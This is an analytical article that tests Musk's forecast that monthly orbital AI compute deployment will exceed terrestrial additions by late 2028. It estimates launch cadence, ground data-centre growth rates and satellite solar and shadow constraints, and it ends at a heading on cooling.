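# Could orbital AI computing outpace data centres on Earth by 2028? The launch and power arithmetic of Musk's forecast

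## What Musk forecast and how it can be tested

Orbital computing for AI means running AI chips on satellites instead of in data centres on the ground, and sending the results down by radio or laser. Companies are interested because the data centres where they train and run AI models need more electricity than many power grids can quickly supply. A satellite in a suitable orbit has sunlight almost all the time and needs no land or grid connection. But companies have to build it, launch it and cool it in a vacuum, and it is hard to repair.

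SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which now includes the AI business xAI, has the largest plans. It has applied to fly up to a million data-centre satellites in low Earth orbit, between 500 and 2,000 km up, according to *全球首富马斯克预言：2029年太空AI算力将远超地面算力* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT Home (IT之家). Google put a first test craft for its Suncatcher project into orbit in October 2026, and Jeff Bezos's rocket company, Blue Origin, has applied to fly up to 51,600 satellites.

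The industry usually measures AI capacity by the electric power the chips draw, because chips differ too much for a count to be useful. A kilowatt (kW) is about what a small room heater uses. One rack of Nvidia's GB300 AI chips, a cabinet about the size of a wardrobe, draws roughly 150 kW, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit*. A gigawatt (GW) is a million kilowatts, or about the output of one large nuclear reactor.

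### The post of 31 October 2026

On 31 October 2026 Musk forecast on X that monthly deployment of orbital compute would overtake that of ground compute around the end of 2028 and greatly exceed it in 2029. The fullest account is *“太空AI时代”很快到来？* (2026), an article on the Chinese finance portal Eastmoney (东方财富网). In its translation, Musk also called ground compute tiny compared with orbital compute.

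The translations differ on how sure Musk was. 东方财富网 uses 可能, which means "may" and which translators also use for "probably". The text of *马斯克：预计2028年底太空AI算力新增规模将超过地面* (2026), from the news outlet 界面 (Jiemian), also uses 可能, but its headline uses the firmer 将, "will". IT之家 uses "will" throughout and gives the date simply as 2028. The hedged version is more likely to be faithful, because translators and headline writers drop a "probably" more often than they add one. It also fits a related claim Musk posted in August, quoted in Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Hit Earth's Power Wall in 2029* (2026), that orbital compute would be the only way to scale AI "probably sometime in 2029". So the forecast is best read as what Musk thinks is likely, with an approximate date.

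Musk may have written the post late on 30 October, US time. IT之家 published its story at 15:37 Chinese time on 31 October, which was 2:37 a.m. in Texas.

Musk was replying to a financial model of SpaceX by Shaun Maguire, a partner at Sequoia, a venture capital firm with a large stake in SpaceX. Maguire projected that SpaceX's revenue would rise from $51.5 billion in 2026 to $274 billion in 2027 and $731 billion in 2028. The projection depends mostly on data centres on the ground, whose capacity Maguire had growing from 1 GW at the start of 2026 to 21 GW at the end of 2028, with each gigawatt bringing in about $40 billion a year. Maguire warned that politics and supply chains made his projections very uncertain. Musk thought they might be too low. Both men gain if investors believe in fast growth, which is a reason to check the forecast against physical quantities, though not evidence that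 it is wrong.

### A monthly rate and a total

Musk forecast that by about the end of 2028, more new AI capacity will go into orbit each month than into service on Earth, and that in 2029 the orbital figure will be far ahead. Both claims concern the amount added per month. 东方财富网 and IT之家, however, both open by saying that computing power in low Earth orbit will far exceed that on the ground by 2029, which sounds like a claim about all the computing power in operation.

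A forecast about the computing added each month is much easier to meet than one about the total, because it leaves out the data centres that already exist. Suppose that at the end of 2028 Earth has 100 GW of AI computing and adds 2 GW a month, while orbit has 5 GW and adds 2.1 GW a month. Musk's first claim would then be true, but orbit would hold less than 5% of the world's total. If both rates stayed the same, orbit would need another 79 years to catch up. Even if orbit added 4 GW a month from then on, twice Earth's rate, the totals would not meet until late 2032.

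It is also easier to meet by chance, because data centres open in large blocks and a month with few openings could coincide with a busy month of launches. A three-month average would be a fairer test than a single month. The test also needs a number for "greatly exceed", which Musk did not give. Doubling seems a modest reading. With the Earth adding 2 GW a month, orbit would then have to add 4 GW.

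The forecast isn't limited to SpaceX's satellites, so Google's and Blue Origin's count too, though either company seems unlikely to contribute much by 2028. The forecast also doesn't depend directly on price, so Google's objection about the cost of orbital computing matters only if cost limits how much anyone chooses to launch.

Orbital computing could also outpace data centres on Earth if growth on the ground slowed, and Musk expects some slowing. In the August post, he gave "power availability & permitting problems on land" as the reason for going to orbit. But SpaceX is itself adding to growth on the ground. On the company's earnings call of 20 October, Musk said it could add about 10 GW on the ground in 2027, as reported in EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity* (2026). That is more than 0.8 GW a month. If SpaceX kept up that pace through 2028,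 its satellites would have to add capacity faster than that just to outpace the company's own construction on the ground, before counting anyone else's data centres.

### Earlier dates from Musk and SpaceX

The October forecast was the latest in a series. In February 2026 Musk told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that space would be the most economical place to put AI "in 36 months but probably closer to 30 months", as quoted in TechCrunch's *Elon Musk is getting serious about orbital data centers*. That means between August 2028 and February 2029. The end of 2028 falls within this window, but the February forecast was about cost and the October one is about quantity, so one could come true without the other.

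In the same conversation, Musk also predicted that within five years SpaceX would each year launch and operate more AI in space than the cumulative total on Earth. This is a far stronger claim than the October one, because it compares a single year of launches with all the AI capacity on Earth. TechCrunch put global data-centre capacity in 2030 at an estimated 200 GW. To match that in a year, SpaceX would have to launch nearly 17 GW a month. The estimate also covers non-AI data centres, so the real target would be lower, but still many gigawatts a month.

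SpaceX was more careful when it wrote for regulators. In May 2026 it filed the document that American companies must publish before they first sell shares to the public, and gave "as early as 2028" as the date for deploying orbital AI computing, according to telecomlive's *SpaceX aims to launch orbital AI computing tests*. R&D World quoted harsher passages from the same filing, in which SpaceX warned that the plans rested on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", and that the timeline for 100 GW in orbit "may be difficult or impossible to determine". Lawyers write such warnings to protect the company from lawsuits and list almost anything that could go wrong, so the warnings are poor evidence that SpaceX privately expects failure. They do show that SpaceX was unwilling to commit to a schedule in a document where a wrong one could cost it money.

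The target dates for a first launch then became earlier. In June, telecomlive reported that SpaceX executives had told investors ahead of the share sale that they aimed for initial demonstrations by late 2027, and The Decoder gave the end of 2027 as the company's target for mass production. On 24 August Musk announced that SpaceX and Nvidia had adapted one of Nvidia's newest systems, a rack of 72 processors called Vera Rubin NVL72, "for launch to orbit in Q4 next year, with significant scale in 2028". OODA Loop's *SpaceX orbital data center launch moved up to 2027, Musk says* quotes the post. Two days later Ehsan (2026), in *Musk Says Nvidia Data Centers Hit Orbit in 2027*, compared this date with the filing, which was then three months old, and told shareholders that the difference mattered. On 7 November, a week after the forecast, Musk spoke by video link at an investment conference in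 New York. Liang (2026), in *Musk targets 3Q27 launch for Nvidia-powered space data centers*, reported that the target for the first launch was by then the third quarter of 2027, with massive scale by 2029.

If the first satellite flies in the third quarter of 2027, SpaceX will have 15 to 18 months to go from one satellite to adding more computing per month than the whole Earth does. If it flies in the fourth quarter, as Musk said in August, the company will have 12 to 15 months. Many people regard SpaceX as an unusually fast builder, and its installed capacity on the ground rose from 0.6 GW to 1.7 GW in the year to 30 September 2026, according to a company filing cited in EconoTimes' *Jeff Pu's 5 GW SpaceX Orbital AI Forecast Exceeds Rack Calculations* (2026). That is a little over 0.09 GW a month. Even 1 GW a month in orbit would be about eleven times as much.

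### What counts as a gigawatt, and what counts as deployed

A data centre uses power for cooling and lighting as well as for its chips, and loses some in its electrical equipment. A site that takes 130 megawatts from the grid (a megawatt is a thousand kilowatts) might give 100 of them to the computers. Satellites have overheads too. The fair comparison is between the power that reaches the computing hardware in each place, called "orbital compute" and "terrestrial compute" here. SpaceX reports a similar figure for its ground sites, called "nameplate compute", which is the number of installed processors times the full power draw of each, leaving out cooling and other facility loads. The 0.6 and 1.7 GW above are nameplate compute.

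The choice between peak and average power can also change a total by a quarter or more. EconoTimes worked through an example from Jeff Pu, an analyst at GF Securities, who expected about 10,000 racks in orbit. The total is 3.5 to 4 GW using Pu's peak power of 350 to 400 kW per rack, and 2.8 GW using Pu's average of 280 kW, both below Pu's headline figure of 5 GW. Average power is the better guide to how much work a satellite can do over a day. However, comparing it with nameplate power on the ground slightly disadvantages orbit, because chips on the ground do not run at full power all the time either.

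The word "deployed" is also ambiguous. A satellite might count once it leaves the launch pad, or only when it has reached its final orbit, passed its checks and begun to compute. The choice matters more the faster launches grow. If SpaceX doubled its launches every three months and each satellite took two months to enter service, the capacity starting work in any month would be 63% of the capacity launched in that month. Musk's February phrase was "launch and be operating", which implies the stricter test. That test suits the October forecast too, because nobody would count a data centre on Earth before its power was on. Monthly deployment therefore means capacity brought into use during the month, excluding satellites that fail before they start work.

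### From gigawatts to launches

With these definitions the forecast becomes a sum about rockets. SpaceX intends to launch the satellites on Starship, its large two-stage rocket, both stages of which it means to recover and fly again. Two terms from the launch business are useful here. The payload is what a rocket carries to orbit, and the cadence is the number of launches in a given period. The cadence that any rate of deployment requires is:

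**launches per month = gigawatts per month ÷ (computing power per satellite × satellites per launch)**

The power per satellite must also be in gigawatts, so 120 kW becomes 0.00012. The 120 kW figure is roughly the average computing power SpaceX has announced for its first AI satellite, Starmind AI1.

According to R&D World, Patel suggested in the February conversation that putting 100 GW of computing in orbit would take on the order of 10,000 Starship launches, about one an hour for a year, and Musk agreed. That implies 10 MW of computing per launch, so each Starship would have to carry about 83 satellites of 120 kW.

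The table applies these figures to three reference rates of new orbital compute: 1, 2 and 4 GW a month. The range is wide enough to allow for disagreement about how fast data centre capacity is being added on Earth.

| New orbital compute per month | Satellites per month, at 120 kW each | Launches per month, at 10 megawatts each | Launches per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 8,333 | 100 | 1,200 |
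| 2 GW | 16,667 | 200 | 2,400 |
| 4 GW | 33,333 | 400 | 4,800 |

SpaceX made a company record of 165 orbital launches in 2025, according to Fortune (2026), using rockets much smaller than Starship. The lowest rate in the table is more than seven times that number. In February, Musk treated rates this high as feasible, noting that airlines make over 100,000 flights a day. He estimated that 20 to 30 Starships could make 10,000 launches a year, which would require each ship to fly about once a day.

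The launch figures are only as reliable as the 10-megawatt figure they are based on. Every number in the last two columns would double if a Starship could carry only half as many satellites, and halve if each satellite provided twice the computing for the same mass.

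## How much AI computing capacity is added on Earth each month

At the end of 2026, companies are adding roughly 2 GW of AI computing capacity a month on Earth. The rate will probably be nearer 4 GW by the end of 2028. Both numbers are rough, because no official body counts AI data centres as they open, and published figures convert to rates from 0.6 to more than 4 GW a month. Much of that spread comes from people measuring different things.

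### The published estimates

The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data-centre construction site by site and sells the results to subscribers. In October, Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast in *Datacenters 2027* that the world would add more than 50 GW of data centres in 2027, or about 4.2 GW a month. They count 60 GW under construction. Forty campuses account for more than 24 GW of the capacity due in 2027, or about 2 GW a month. Most of these campuses are over half finished, with their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment already in place.

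Ontiveros and colleagues were responding to Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter. He had called an earlier SemiAnalysis forecast of 43 GW too aggressive and guessed about 25 GW, which he described as a hunch. SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in defending its numbers, but a list of half-built campuses is better evidence than a hunch, and Gerstner's figure allows for almost nothing beyond those 40.

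Gartner, a market research firm, expects data centres' power demand to grow from 104 GW in 2025 to 132 GW in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI servers will consume more power than all conventional data center hardware*. That is an increase of 28 GW, or 2.3 GW a month. Gartner also forecasts 290 GW for 2030, according to ICTbusiness' *Data Center Electricity Consumption Set to Grow 26 Percent in 2026*. That implies growth of about 40 GW a year, or 3.3 GW a month, from 2027 through 2030. Both forecasts cover data centres of every kind, including the ones that run websites and company records.

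Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, estimated that AI data centres alone had about 30 GW of power capacity around the start of 2026, including cooling and other overheads, according to Aigazine's *AI data center power hits 30 GW*. Epoch's Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Power grows more slowly than computing because each generation of chips does more work per watt. If that improvement is about 30% a year, power capacity doubles annually, and AI data centres will have gained some 30 GW in 2026, or 2.5 GW a month.

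An event report from ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's national oil company, put the capacity added in the United States in 2025 at 12 GW, or 1 GW a month, again for all data centres. An oil company is a weak source for this, but the figure is plausible. Arnold (2026), an analyst at the energy research firm BloombergNEF, reported that more than 23 GW was under construction worldwide in September 2025, about three-quarters of it in the US. If the US kept that share of the 50 GW that SemiAnalysis expects in 2027, it would add about 3.1 GW a month. Musk's forecast concerns the whole Earth, so the US figure is only part of the total that orbital additions would have to exceed.

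| Estimate | What it counts | GW a year | GW a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADNOC, US, 2025 | All data centres | 12 | 1.0 |
| Gartner, world, 2026, in Tom's Hardware | All data centres | 28 | 2.3 |
| Epoch AI's total, doubled in 2026 | AI data centres, whole sites | 30 | 2.5 |
| Gerstner's guess, world, 2027 | Data centres | 25 | 2.1 |
| Ontiveros and colleagues, world, 2027 | Data centres | over 50 | over 4.2 |
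| Gartner, world, 2027–2030 average, in ICTbusiness | All data centres | 40 | 3.3 |

### Why they disagree

Some of these figures measure the power used by a whole site, including power that doesn't reach the computers. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) uses a default ratio of total site power to computer power of about 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for other operators. The cost estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* are $44 billion per gigawatt of server power and about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which imply a ratio of almost 1.5.

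A ratio of 1.3 seems a fair middle value. Dividing Epoch's 30 GW a year by it gives 23 GW of computing, or 1.9 GW a month. SemiAnalysis's 50 GW needs no reduction if it already refers to computing power, but if it refers to whole sites, it falls to 38 GW, or 3.2 GW a month.

Gartner's 28 GW includes servers that aren't used for AI, so it has to be reduced further. Gartner expects AI servers to use more electricity than all conventional data-centre hardware by 2027, so AI must account for most of the growth. If AI's share is three-quarters, which is a guess, and the 28 GW refers to whole sites, then about 16 GW of it is AI computing, or 1.3 GW a month.

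Estimates based on electricity use are much lower. Gartner expects data centres to consume 565 terawatt-hours in 2026, up from 447 in 2025. The extra 118 terawatt-hours equal a constant load of 13.5 GW over a year, less than half of Gartner's figure of 28 GW for added demand. The estimate is lower because a data centre that opens in December adds little to that year's consumption, and most sites run below full power.

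The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts growth in data centres' electricity use at 17% for 2025, and higher for sites that specialise in AI. Applied to Gartner's total for that year, 17% growth is about 65 terawatt-hours, which is an increase in continuous demand of only 0.6 GW a month. This figure is useful for planning power stations but is a poor guide to new computing capacity.

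Announcements err in the other direction, because the total of a year's deals is far larger than the capacity switched on that year. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *AI energy use* projected that OpenAI's Stargate project would exceed 9 GW by 2029, but only 0.3 GW was operating at the time. Microsoft signed contracts for 10 GW in the first seven months of 2026, according to *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), but that capacity will arrive in late 2027 and 2028.

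Researchers also use different data. Mytton's *AI data center energy in 2026* compares three of the standard studies. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses equipment shipments in the US, and the IEA extends that approach to the world. EPRI, an American research institute for the power industry, starts from existing and announced construction projects and assumes that some share of them will be completed. Shipments include chips that don't yet have a building to house them, and estimates based on projects depend on how many fail.

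The ideal method would be to add up the capacity of real sites as they open. Epoch AI does this with satellite pictures and permits, but the 86 sites in its *AI data centers* held only an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing in September.

### A check from chip sales

Counting chips is another way to estimate the same number, because nobody can add AI capacity without them. The usual unit is the computing power of one H100, an Nvidia processor released in 2022. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported that the large sites on Epoch's list had about 12 million H100 equivalents in July 2026, or 27% of all the AI computing deployed in the world. The world total was therefore about 44 million.

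If that total had grown 2.6-fold in a year, as Li's figure suggests, it stood at 17 million in July 2025, and the world added 27 million in between. Nvidia's GB300, the processor that SpaceX is now installing, does about two and a half times the work of an H100. A rack of 72 draws 140 kW, according to Nishball, Myana and Holbrook (2026), in *To Boldly Go*, which is 1.94 kW per processor. So:

**27 million H100 equivalents ÷ 12 months ÷ 2.5 = about 0.9 million GB300 equivalents per month**

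**0.9 million × 1.94 kW = about 1.8 GW per month**

This estimate could be too high or too low. Many of the chips that companies installed that year do less work per watt than a GB300, so they would need more power for the same computing. But Epoch's list includes sites still under construction. If the 12 million includes processors not yet running, both the world total and the answer are too high.

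Nvidia's sales imply a similar figure. In the investment newsletter *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) estimated that the chips SpaceX needs for its 2027 plans would cost between 29% and 58% of Nvidia's current annual revenue. Those plans come to about 10 GW, so Nvidia must be selling enough chips for roughly 17 to 34 GW a year, or 1.4 to 2.9 GW a month. This doesn't include Google's and Amazon's own chips.

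Spending gives a lower bound on the capacity added each month. Arnold put the 2026 capital budgets of the 14 largest publicly owned data-centre operators at close to $750 billion. At Epoch's figure of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, that would pay for 17 GW, or 1.4 GW a month, though some of the money goes to other things. Spending by private companies and smaller operators would add to this total.

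Most of these methods give estimates between 1.3 and 2.9 GW a month, but they share some data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. For late 2026, 2 GW a month is a sensible round figure. It may be a little low, because the chip calculation averages over a year that ended in July and sales have kept growing.

### SpaceX's construction on the ground

SpaceX's ground capacity is growing fast from a small base. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) reported 0.4 GW of nameplate compute in mid-2025, 1 GW at the end of March 2026 and 1.4 GW at the end of June. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) gives 1.7 GW for 30 September. Additions slowed slightly, from 0.4 GW in the second quarter to 0.3 GW in the third.

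Meeting its targets would require a sharp acceleration. On the October call, Musk said he expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of 2026. He expected at least 13 GW by the end of 2027, including the 10 GW planned for that year.

| Date | Nameplate compute | Added per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2026 | 1.0 GW | |
| 30 June 2026 | 1.4 GW | 0.13 GW |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | 0.10 GW |
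| 31 December 2026 (target) | 2.5–3 GW | 0.27–0.43 GW |
| 31 December 2027 (target) | 13 GW | 0.83–0.88 GW |

The target for the end of 2026 fits what Musk said about chips. SpaceX expected to install about 200,000 GB300s in each remaining month of the year, according to 金融界's account of the call, *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026). At 1.94 kW each, that is 0.39 GW a month. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors estimated 0.28 to 0.44 GW, assuming 1.4 to 2 kW per processor and up to 220,000 processors. It also found one transcript that quoted Musk as saying 20,000 a month, but rejected that figure because so few chips could not provide the capacity SpaceX expected by the end of October.

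The 2027 target is harder to reconcile with the planned number of chips. Musk told investors that SpaceX would keep up the same pace of 200,000 processors a month in 2027, mostly with the newer Vera Rubin. That would be 2.4 million in the year. To make up 10 GW, each would have to draw 4.2 kW, more than twice as much as a GB300. Newer processors draw more power, but SpaceX may well also have to install more than 200,000 a month.

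The plans have also grown quickly. In prepared remarks on an August call, Musk put the total for the end of 2027 closer to 10 GW than 5. That might take over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026) reports that later on the same call, Musk set a "tentative target" of 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027, and thought SpaceX would still get close to 15 GW if there were delays. By October, SpaceX planned to add 20 GW of power and cooling in 2027 alone, deliberately more than the chips would need.

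SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the American securities regulator, lists the company's ability to "obtain sufficient power, GPUs, other critical components" among the things that might not go as expected. This is standard legal caution, but the problems listed are the right ones.

Ontiveros and colleagues estimated in August that SpaceX would reach about 10 GW by the end of 2027, up from 2 GW a year earlier, an average increase of 0.67 GW a month. They had evidence that SpaceX was building unusually fast. Its gas-fired power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, grew from 27 turbines producing about 0.5 GW in February 2026 to 69 producing over 1.2 GW in July. One new building, nicknamed MiniHard, was on course to reach 0.45 to 0.5 GW about five months after its walls started going up.

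That construction amounts to about 0.1 GW a month. To add 10 GW in a year, SpaceX would need to run about eight such projects at once, and SemiAnalysis acknowledged that SpaceX would have to search the whole country for sites with gas and easy permits. SpaceX therefore seems likely to fall short, but even half the target would be more than 0.4 GW a month, four times the third-quarter pace.

SpaceX's full target of 0.83 GW a month would be about a fifth of what SemiAnalysis expects the whole world to add each month in 2027. The company seems unlikely to stop building on the ground in 2028. To get from Musk's 13 GW to the 21 GW in Maguire's model, it would have to add 8 GW that year, or 0.67 GW a month.

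Analysts expect SpaceX's capital spending to rise from about $70 billion in 2026 to $197 billion in 2028 (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). Some of that will pay for rockets and satellites, so the forecast is weaker evidence about data centres.

### The rate at the end of 2028

The best guide to growth is the trend in chip sales. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives a faster rate, 3.3-fold a year, but that rate is for total capacity since 2022 and includes the surge of 2023. Because chips do 30% more work per watt each year, 2.5-fold annual growth in computing power means about 1.9-fold growth in electrical power.

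The three cases below all start from 2 GW added a month at the end of 2026. In the low case, additions stay at that rate. In the high case, the trend in chip sales continues for two more years. In the middle case, additions grow by 40% a year, less than half the trend rate.

| Case | Yearly growth in the monthly rate | Computing added in 2027 | Monthly rate at the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 24 GW | 2 GW |
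| Middle | 40% | 29 GW | 3.9 GW |
| High | 90% | 34 GW | 7.2 GW |

The high case's 34 GW of computing in 2027 would mean about 44 GW of whole sites, which is below SemiAnalysis's current forecast and close to its earlier one. The middle case is about 37 GW of whole sites, halfway between the SemiAnalysis and Gerstner figures.

Growth may fall below the trend, mainly because power is hard to get. In the United States, a new site can wait five to seven years for a grid connection, according to Nishball and colleagues. Developers avoid the queue by converting bitcoin mines that already have power or by burning gas on site. But gas plants need air-pollution permits, and the large turbine manufacturers, such as GE Vernova and Siemens Energy, have little spare capacity for projects planned to open before 2030.

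Forecasters disagree about how much this will slow construction by 2028. On the October call, Musk said power, cooling and infrastructure were tighter limits than chips, and Gartner's analysts also regard power as the constraint. But Nishball and colleagues think chip manufacturing will be the limit for the next few years, and in SemiAnalysis's model, data-centre additions accelerate in both 2027 and 2028.

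SemiAnalysis has the better case for the period through 2028. Much of the capacity due to open in late 2028 is already under contract, including part of Microsoft's 10 GW, and a developer who has only now joined the queue for a grid connection would not have opened by then anyway. Power shortages could slow growth far more after 2028.

Nishball and colleagues also modelled a scenario they call "Elon Musk", in which building on Earth becomes so difficult that companies turn to space. Additions on the ground peak in 2028 and then stay low for decades. Even in this scenario, capacity on Earth would be growing at close to its fastest rate ever when Musk expects orbit to overtake it.

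Past forecasts have also tended to be too low. *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035* (James, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data centres' power needs in 2035 from 106 GW to 194 GW within seven months. The 106 GW forecast was itself 36% higher than the one before it. Forecasts can also be too high, but the recent record gives little reason to lower the middle case.

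Of the three reference rates, the evidence best supports 4 GW a month for the end of 2028. The high case is well above that. If "greatly exceed" means only doubling the rate on the ground, satellites would have to add about 8 GW a month in 2029.

Construction on Earth would have to fall to half its present pace to add only 1 GW a month, and SpaceX's own target for 2027 would account for nearly all of that. A collapse in AI investment could slow construction that much, but it would probably also remove the funding for orbital data centres.

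A rate of 2 GW a month is still a useful lenient test. Orbit would have to exceed it even if monthly additions on Earth stopped growing now. It could also be enough in the middle case if chip supply were the limit everywhere, because each processor put in a satellite would be one fewer for a data centre on Earth. With enough chips for 4 GW a month in total, orbit would add more capacity than Earth at just over 2 GW a month, but this would take more than half of the world's new AI chips.

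## Power and cooling for a computing satellite

A computing satellite turns sunlight into electricity to run its chips, then must shed nearly all that energy as heat. Dwarkesh Patel, preparing for the February interview with Musk, used the rule of thumb that each watt of computing needs about one watt of solar power and one watt of cooling. The chips are much the same as on the ground, so the engineering problem is mostly how to build large, light panels.

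SpaceX's Starmind AI1 is a good worked example because the company has published its main dimensions. SpaceX's page for the satellite, *STARMIND*, says the computing hardware will draw 150 kW at peak and 120 kW on average, and that the unfolded satellite will be 70 m wide and 20 m tall. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* reports that it will orbit at about 600 km and have up to 110 square metres of radiator, the panels that shed its heat. Musk compared the computing payload to one 140 kW GB300 rack, so an AI1 is roughly one data-centre cabinet with its own power supply and cooling.

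The Vera Rubin rack that SpaceX and Nvidia plan to launch in 2027 may need much more power. If it draws the 350 to 400 kW at peak that the analyst Jeff Pu assumes, SpaceX will have to build a satellite more than twice the size of AI1 or run the rack well below full power. The areas per gigawatt worked out below would hardly change, because the panels and radiators grow in proportion to the power.

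### From sunlight to electricity

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,361 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun. A solar cell that converts 22% of it produces about 300 watts. For AI1's peak power, that means:

**150,000 W ÷ (1,361 W/m² × 0.22) = about 500 square metres**

A real array has to be larger, partly because cells don't fill the whole panel. *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the study behind Google's Suncatcher project, assumes that they cover 90% of it, which alone raises the area to 557 square metres. Wiring and power electronics also waste some of the electricity, and cells convert less sunlight when they are hot. Quartz (2026) reports that AI1's panels will produce 150 kW in total at 250 watts per square metre, so they would cover 600 square metres and turn 18% of the sunlight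 into usable power.

Estimates for SpaceX's existing designs fall on both sides of 250 watts per square metre. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the Starlink v2 mini, an internet satellite, at about 28 kW from 105 square metres, or nearly 270 watts per square metre. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) uses 50.4 kW and 257 square metres for the larger Starlink V3, or only 196 watts per square metre. At that rate, AI1 would need 765 square metres. SpaceX's figure is believable, but it leaves little margin for underperformance.

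Solar panels also lose power over time because radiation damages their cells. Satellite builders have traditionally bought cells made of several layers of costly semiconductors, and those on China's Gaofen-3 satellite lost only about 0.18% of their power a year. Starlink satellites use ordinary silicon cells, which cost around a hundredth as much per watt. Forethought assumes that these lose 8% a year, which leaves 66% of their original power after five years. At that rate, AI1's 150 kW would fall below 120 kW after about two years and eight months, and to 99 kW after five years.

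SpaceX could fit a larger array. To have 120 kW left after five years, a satellite would need 182 kW at launch, or about 730 square metres of array. SpaceX may not need to make up all of the lost power, because Forethought also expects about 9% of the processors to fail each year, based on failures in a large cluster that Meta ran on the ground. Nobody can replace them in orbit, so 62% would still work after five years, and demand for power would fall roughly in line with supply. These losses hardly affect how much capacity a satellite adds in its first month, but they greatly affect how much still works in 2033.

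### Orbit and shadow

At 600 km, a satellite circles the Earth every 97 minutes, and in most orbits it passes through the Earth's shadow each time. A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit follows the line between day and night, with the Sun always off to one side. The orbit's plane has to turn once a year to stay on that line as the Earth moves round the Sun. This takes no fuel, because the pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge turns the plane of a suitably tilted orbit at the right speed.

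Engineers call any orbit that turns at this speed sun-synchronous. SpaceX uses this term for AI1, but it also covers orbits that cross the equator at noon and midnight, in which a satellite spends more than a third of its time in the dark. Since SpaceX also promises continuous solar power, it must mean a dawn–dusk orbit or something very close to one. Google's researchers chose the same kind of orbit, as did Bargatin, Jin and colleagues (2025) in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers*.

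A satellite in a dawn–dusk orbit at 600 km is in sunlight almost continuously, about 96% of the time over a year, which is close to the 95% that Forethought assumes. Because the Earth's axis is tilted, there are about three months around one of the solstices when the satellite passes through the Earth's shadow on each orbit, for up to 21 minutes.

Patel wrote that such a satellite needs no batteries. That is nearly right if the operator lets the chips idle in Earth's shadow and stores only enough power for the satellite's controls. The satellite would lose about 4% of the year's computing, all in one season around a solstice, when it would lose as much as a fifth of its working time. An operator could spread the loss across the year by putting half the fleet in orbits that run north on the dawn side and half in orbits that run north on the dusk side, because their seasons of shadow come six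 months apart.

In the worst case, a satellite at 600 km spends 35 minutes of each orbit in shadow. AI1's 150 kW array would then average 95 kW. To run 120 kW of chips continuously, the satellite would need at least 190 kW of panels and about 70 kWh from a battery on every orbit. The battery would go through more than 27,000 charging cycles in five years. Batteries survive that many cycles only if each cycle uses a small part of their capacity. If the limit were 30%, AI1 would need a battery of about 240 kWh, which means over a tonne of lithium-ion cells at 0.2 kWh per kilogram. SpaceX's figures imply that the entire satellite weighs only about two tonnes.

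Flying higher would also reduce the time in shadow. Above about 1,400 km, which is within the range SpaceX has applied for, a dawn–dusk orbit is never in shadow. But radiation rises steeply with height. Forethought estimates that the yearly dose behind a centimetre of aluminium is about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) at 550 km and 1,000 to 2,000 rad at 800 km. Avoiding the extra radiation is worth losing 4% of the year's computing to shadow.

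### Does a panel yield five or eight times as much in orbit?

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy a year as one on the ground at mid-latitude. Forethought estimates three to five times as much as at a good site on the ground. Patel's figures of 40% stronger sunlight and almost no darkness work out to 5.6 times as much.

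They differ mainly in the site on the ground. Manufacturers rate panels under standard sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. A solar farm's capacity factor is its average output as a share of that rating, including the losses from nights, clouds and low sun. A panel in orbit gets 1.361 times the standard sunlight for 95% of the time, so its advantage over a panel on the ground is 1.29 divided by the farm's capacity factor. The last column allows for 8% ageing a year in orbit and none on the ground.

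| Capacity factor on the ground | Advantage of a new panel in orbit | Average over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 32% (very sunny site) | 4.0 times | 3.3 times |
| 28% | 4.6 times | 3.8 times |
| 25% | 5.2 times | 4.2 times |
| 16% (cloudier site) | 8.1 times | 6.6 times |

The figure of five times is fair for a new panel in orbit compared with an ordinary solar farm, but eight times is true only where few people would choose to run a data centre on solar power. Forethought's range is the best supported, because a company that wanted cheap solar power on the ground would build somewhere sunny.

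The steadiness of the supply is probably worth more than the extra energy. Forethought estimates that an off-grid data centre running on solar alone would need 4.6 kW of panels and 80 kilowatt-hours of batteries for each kilowatt of constant power. In orbit, 1.6 kW of panels would be enough, including the allowance for ageing. But few operators on the ground have to rely on solar alone. SpaceX itself burns gas in Mississippi, and gas turbines can run all night. The advantage of solar panels in orbit therefore matters for cost, but it is little help in judging whether anyone can launch enough of them by 2028.

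### Getting rid of the heat

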